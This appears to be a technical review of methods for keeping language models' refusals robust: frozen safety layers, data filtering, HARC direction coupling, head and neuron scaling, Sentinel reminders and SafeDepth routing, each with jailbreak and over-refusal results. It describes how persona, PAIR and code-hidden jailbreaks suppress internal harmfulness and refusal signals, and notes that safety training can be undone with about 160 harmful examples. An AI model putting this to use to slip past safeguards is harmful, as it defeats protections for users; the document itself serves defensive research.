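Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes keeping the weights of the safety layers fixed while training the rest. In ordinary fine-tuning, each step moves a layer's weights $W_\ell$ in the direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The method adds a switch $c_\ell$:

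$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell - \eta\, c_\ell\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_\ell}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_\ell$ is 0 for the safety layers and 1 for all others. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this freezes layers 6 to 12, about a fifth of the network. Freezing these layers also takes less computation than training every layer.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports fine-tuning models on ordinary data and on three kinds of data meant to damage safety: implicit attacks, backdoors and openly harmful examples. According to a seminar summary of the paper, the models with frozen layers gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the task. According to the same summary, the study covered few models, used a private dataset of only 721 items, and did not test strong jailbreaks.

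To test whether layers 6 to 12 in particular matter for refusals, an experiment must also freeze seven other layers, such as 20 to 26, and train until the model does equally well on the new task. A comparison with full fine-tuning isn't enough, because freezing any seven layers leaves fewer weights to change and may therefore preserve more of the model's original behaviour. If refusals persist only when layers 6 to 12 are frozen, those layers have a special role.

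Even then, fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour by changing the input that the frozen layers get from layers 0 to 5 or how layers 13 to 31 use their output.

Freezing whole layers may also protect more than necessary. In work described by NC State, researchers sorted a model's components into those critical for safety, those critical for usefulness, those that serve both, and those that are redundant. Freezing certain safety-critical components during fine-tuning preserved safety while the model adapted to new tasks. The researchers also trained safety into the redundant components with little loss of other abilities. They conclude that the basic unit of safety is the neuron, which agrees with the earlier finding that ablating a tiny set of safety neurons lowers refusal rates.

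Qi and colleagues' method also protects refusals, but without choosing any layers. It penalises changes to the model's first few answer tokens, which discourages changes in any layer that would alter those tokens.

Another option is to leave every layer trainable and remove the fine-tuning examples that damage safety, even though they can look harmless. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) identifies layers that are sensitive to safety and uses their internal states to find these examples. Removing them reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to safety.

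Filtering training examples requires only that the chosen layers carry information about which examples will do damage. As with a monitor, those layers don't have to produce the refusals. To show that the choice of layer matters, the researchers would have to compare filtering by the chosen layers with filtering by other layers and with removing the same number of random examples. Filtering helps a company that wants to keep its model safe, but an attacker who controls the training data can skip it.

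### Linking harmfulness to refusal

*HARC* trains a model to activate its harmfulness and refusal directions together. The method is motivated by how three kinds of jailbreak affected the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompts that assigned the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. PAIR's rewritten requests did the reverse, and requests hidden in code suppressed both. If harmful prompts reliably activated both directions, an attacker would have to suppress both instead of one.

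The method measures harmfulness at the last token of the user's question and refusal at a template token after it:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{question}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{template}}, v_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $h$ is the state at the given position and $v$ is the direction. On harmful prompts, training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

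until both values reach a margin $m$. If $m$ is 0.5 and the values are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4 and all of it comes from the missing refusal signal. On harmless prompts, a similar loss penalises any positive value. The method applies the same losses to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed from answers. Further terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its original predictions on harmless prompts.

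The loss raises the harmfulness and refusal signals separately on the harmful training prompts. Neither part of the loss makes refusal depend on harmfulness, although the paper calls this coupling. A new jailbreak that activates only one direction could still succeed, unless the model has learned a connection between them that works beyond those prompts.

To choose the layers, the method looks for places where harmfulness and refusal are distinct, but where each has similar directions in the prompt and the answer:

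$$\text{score}(\ell) = \big(1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1 - |\cos(v'_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v'_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v'_{\text{ref}})|$$

A prime marks a direction from the answer. The score is 0.52 if the first two cosines are 0.1 and the last two are 0.8. It falls to 0.03 if all four are 0.8, because harmfulness and refusal are then nearly the same direction.

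The search selected layers 25 to 28 of 32 in the Llama model and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, around 80 to 90% of the way through each model. It excluded the last few layers, and in both models the selected band ends at the highest layer allowed, so later layers might have scored even better. The table gives results for the Llama model, with jailbreak success averaged over four kinds of jailbreak and ability averaged over five benchmarks.

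| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| refusal examples only | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1 |
| coupling | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| coupling plus preference training | 1.5% | 10.0% | 66.0 |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend also train a model's internal states, but do not specifically target these two directions. RepBend stopped slightly more jailbreaks than coupling, but made the model refuse almost nine in ten safe prompts. On a second over-refusal benchmark, coupling raised the refusal rate from 7.4% to 8.1%. In the Qwen model, coupling reduced the jailbreak success rate from 63.2% to 13.3% and lowered refusals on both over-refusal benchmarks.

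The row for refusal examples only is the closest comparison, because that model trained on the same data. The paper attributes the difference to coupling, but the coupled model was also trained with the term that preserves its original predictions on harmless prompts. That term alone could explain much of the drop in over-refusal.

Coupling lowered the success rate of requests hidden in code only from 35.0% to 29.0%. These requests barely activated either direction in the original model. The directions were computed from AdvBench and ordinary conversations, and the paper suggests including such attacks as well. Someone with access to the weights can also undo the training with about 160 harmful examples, perhaps because it changes so little of the model.

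The parameter search varied only the weights of the loss terms, so the results don't show that late layers are the best place for this training. Training that targets layers 25 to 28 can also change the weights of earlier layers, if it is allowed to update them, because a state at layer 27 depends on the layers before it. However, the two directions became more similar mainly in and after the selected layers, and changed little before them.

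### Scaling the heads and neurons behind refusals

A developer can also strengthen existing components without further training. Chu and colleagues multiplied the output weights of selected attention heads and neurons by a constant:

$$W \leftarrow \alpha W$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ is 2 for the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and 1.5 for the top 1% of safety neurons. With $\alpha$ at 2, a head that previously added the vector (1, 3) to the residual stream would add (2, 6).

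This makes it possible to compare strengthening the parts that respond to harmful words with strengthening the parts that push towards refusal. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench requests, averaged across six models. ADV-LLM uses another language model trained to write attack strings like GCG's.

| Components strengthened | Safe responses, GCG | Safe responses, ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|
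| none | 42.2% | 9.0% |
| detection heads | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| refusal heads | 64.0% | 28.7% |
| safety neurons | 72.2% | 34.3% |
| detection and refusal heads | 75.2% | 50.2% |
| all three | 85.5% | 56.2% |

Strengthening detection heads worked about as well as strengthening refusal heads. Under the GCG attack, detection heads gave the higher safety rate in four models and refusal heads in two. Safety neurons did best on average, but mainly because of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where they raised the rate to 88% while neither group of heads raised it above 52%. The comparison between neurons and heads isn't fair, because the groups differ in size and in how strongly Chu and colleagues scaled them.

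Strengthening more components doesn't always help. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling both groups of heads gave 89% safe responses under ADV-LLM, but scaling the safety neurons as well lowered this to 27%. The share of safe responses to plain harmful requests also fell, from 100% to 91%. Doubling the signal may give later layers inputs outside their normal range, making their responses unpredictable.

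Chu and colleagues then made the best combination for each model permanent and generated new GCG strings against the edited models. The average safety rate was about 70%, compared with 43% for the original models. This is a better test than the first because the attacker could adapt to the edits.

The edits made five of the six models refuse more often on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Refusals rose most in the Mistral model, from 31.6% to 48.3%, and fell only in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 69.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by about 2 percentage points on average, but some models were damaged considerably: Qwen2.5 lost nearly 8 points on a test of physical common sense, and Llama 2's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.6 to 18.4.

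Layer-specific editing, a method from 2024, edits whole layers instead of individual components. It identified safety-critical layers mainly in the early part of the network. It then trained these layers and some additional ones towards safe responses decoded from other selected layers, so the edited layers may not be the ones that supplied those responses.

### Choosing a reminder before the answer

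Weng and colleagues use middle and late layers to decide whether a request needs an extra instruction. Their system, Sentinel, reads the layer-by-layer measurements behind the perception and decision scores after the model processes the prompt but before it writes anything. A classifier estimates whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse. The system then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither.

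For example, if the model seems about to refuse "How do I kill a process?", the system could add a reminder to be helpful. The reminder comes after the user's request, so the model can reuse the states it has already computed and process only the new text.

The researchers tested this on eight models, using jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, harmless prompts the models had previously refused, and ordinary harmless requests. They kept all versions of a request in the same part of the data split, so the classifier never had to classify a request it had trained on.

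| Reminder | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals of previously refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| always helpfulness | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| always safety | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| always both | 45.73% | 0.13% | 76.70% |
| chosen from perception only | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% |
| chosen from decision only | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% |
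| chosen from both | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

The rates without a reminder are high because the researchers selected prompts on which the models had already failed, so the 96% success rate does not apply to jailbreaks in general. With Sentinel, more than a third of these jailbreaks still succeed and more than half of the earlier over-refusals remain.

Some of the improvement comes from adding any text at all. Even the helpfulness reminder, which told the model to be more helpful, lowered jailbreak success from 95.97% to 68.22%. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording, so adding a sentence at the end may disrupt them regardless of what it asks for. But the choice of reminder also matters, since using both scores worked better than using either one alone on jailbreaks and previous over-refusals.

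At the rates in the table, adding the safety reminder to every prompt would also cause 29,000 refusals per million ordinary requests, compared with 1,300 for Sentinel. The average error that Weng and colleagues report weights the three groups equally, so it understates this difference for a service that receives mostly ordinary requests.

Sentinel reads internal states without changing them, and the reminder passes through the whole network from layer 0. Sentinel's success shows that the layers it reads help predict what will go wrong, but not that changing them directly would prevent it.

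### Training a router to choose which layers run

Skipping layers can make a model less safe, as the experiments on FlexiDepth showed. To address this problem, Li and Harris trained a safer alternative, SafeDepth, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A small network called a router determines, for each token and layer, whether to run the full layer or skip most of it. The router's inputs are the token's state, the layer number and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the answer. The original model's weights stay fixed.

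When SafeDepth skips a layer, it still computes the keys and values that later tokens need for attention. A small adapter replaces the rest of the layer. In the first stage of training, the router and adapters learn to save computation while keeping the model's predictions close to the full model's.

In the second stage, the router learns from complete unsafe answers:

1. Change the decision at one layer for every token in the prompt, then generate the answer again.
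2. If the new answer is safe, return to the original decisions and change them at that layer one token at a time.
3. If no single change works, try a limited number of combinations.
4. Train the router to prefer the successful changes, while keeping the decisions that already led to safe and useful answers.

The search lets the router skip a layer as well as restore one, which matters because Li and Harris found that running an extra layer sometimes made an answer less safe. The next table compares the trained system with FlexiDepth and the full model, with computation measured in trillions of operations.

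| Measure | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench human jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| Harmful responses, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 21.00% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.95% | 65.52% | 58.79% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |
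| Computation per response, WildJailbreak | 3.969 | 7.072 | 5.340 |
| Computation per response, GSM8K | 3.697 | 3.193 | 2.598 |

SafeDepth is much safer than FlexiDepth but still much less safe than the full model. It loses about 8 percentage points on MMLU compared with the full model, while FlexiDepth loses less than 2. On GSM8K, SafeDepth saves about 30% of the full model's computation. On WildJailbreak, however, it uses about a third more, because its answers are on average twice as long as the full model's, which include short refusals.

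To test the effect of safety training, Li and Harris removed the second stage of training. The router then refused 15.2% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 4.0% after the full training. The rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak was also higher, at 46.8% compared with 30.2%, though the two figures may come from different samples. The main WildJailbreak results are all multiples of 1/96, which suggests 96 prompts, but no number of responses out of 96 rounds to 46.8%.

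SafeDepth's router learns from changes that made whole answers safe, so its training directly tests where changes help. This doesn't require a theory of which layers recognise harm. But the router's decisions apply to a model that skips layers, so they don't show that strengthening the same layers would make a model running all 32 safer.

### Is the best layer to read the best layer to change?

Methods for similar Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters have focused on quite different layers:

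| Use of the layers | Layers | Relative depth | How researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| freezing during fine-tuning | 6–12 | 0.19–0.39 | similarity between prompts and effects on over-refusal |
| choosing a reminder | 11–18 | 0.35–0.58 | readable harmfulness and refusal writing |
| restoring one skipped layer | 18 and 20 (counted from 1) | 0.55 and 0.61 | effect on harmful answers |
| linking harmfulness to refusal | 25–28 | 0.81–0.90 | angles between directions |

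Freezing protects weights that already work, while coupling needs a layer where two directions are separate. These methods may therefore need different layers, and finding a layer that suits one gives only limited guidance about where to apply another.

There is also a mathematical reason why reading and changing can work best at different layers. Suppose $s$ is the model's final refusal score and an experimenter adds a small vector $\varepsilon d$ to the state $h_\ell$. The score changes by approximately

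$$\Delta s \approx \varepsilon\, d \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The gradient on the right describes how the remaining layers respond to a change at layer $\ell$. A probe's accuracy depends instead on how far apart harmful and harmless states are relative to the variation within each group. For example, the groups might be ten standard deviations apart at layer 20 in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, but only two standard deviations apart at layer 8 in a direction that later layers amplify into a refusal. The probe would then work better at layer 20 and the intervention at layer 8.

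In two experiments outside safety, one with Nadaf's function vectors and one with Jiang's bracket-counting model, the best layer to change came before the best layer to read. These results show that the most readable layer is not always the most effective one to change, but they don't show where a change would best improve refusals.

The closest test for refusals described so far compared steering at three depths of Llama 2 7B. Steering in early layers had the largest effect, by a moderate margin. But that experiment made a safe model unsafe, and the best layers for adding refusals could be different. Counting only harmful answers would also be misleading, because a model that refuses everything would get an excellent score.

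Testing an intervention at different layers can expose this kind of damage. In tests of AnchorRep on Mistral-7B, intervening at 43 to 47% of the network's depth made the model unusable. In a 2026 sweep across the layers of one vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, attacks succeeded least often when the intervention was in the middle layers, but the margins were small. Intervening in the middle of the network can therefore work well in some cases and damage the model in others, and the type and strength of the intervention may matter as much as its depth.

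A fair sweep across layers has to adjust the strength of the intervention at each layer. Residual stream vectors usually grow with depth, so a vector of length 10 might be half as long as the state at an early layer and a twentieth as long near the end. Using the same vector at both layers would favour the early one. Scaling the change to a fixed fraction of the state's length helps, although later layers may still be more sensitive in some places than in others. A better comparison would try several strengths at each layer and measure how many jailbreaks the model refuses when over-refusal and loss of ability are held equal.

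Choosing the best of many layers also makes chance differences look meaningful. Suppose an intervention works equally well at all 32 layers, and 20% of jailbreaks still succeed. If a developer tested each layer on its own random sample of 100 jailbreaks, only about 12% would typically succeed at the best layer, by luck. Using the same prompts at every layer would reduce this error but might not remove it. The developer would need to test the chosen layer again on new prompts, including harmless ones such as "How do I kill a process?".
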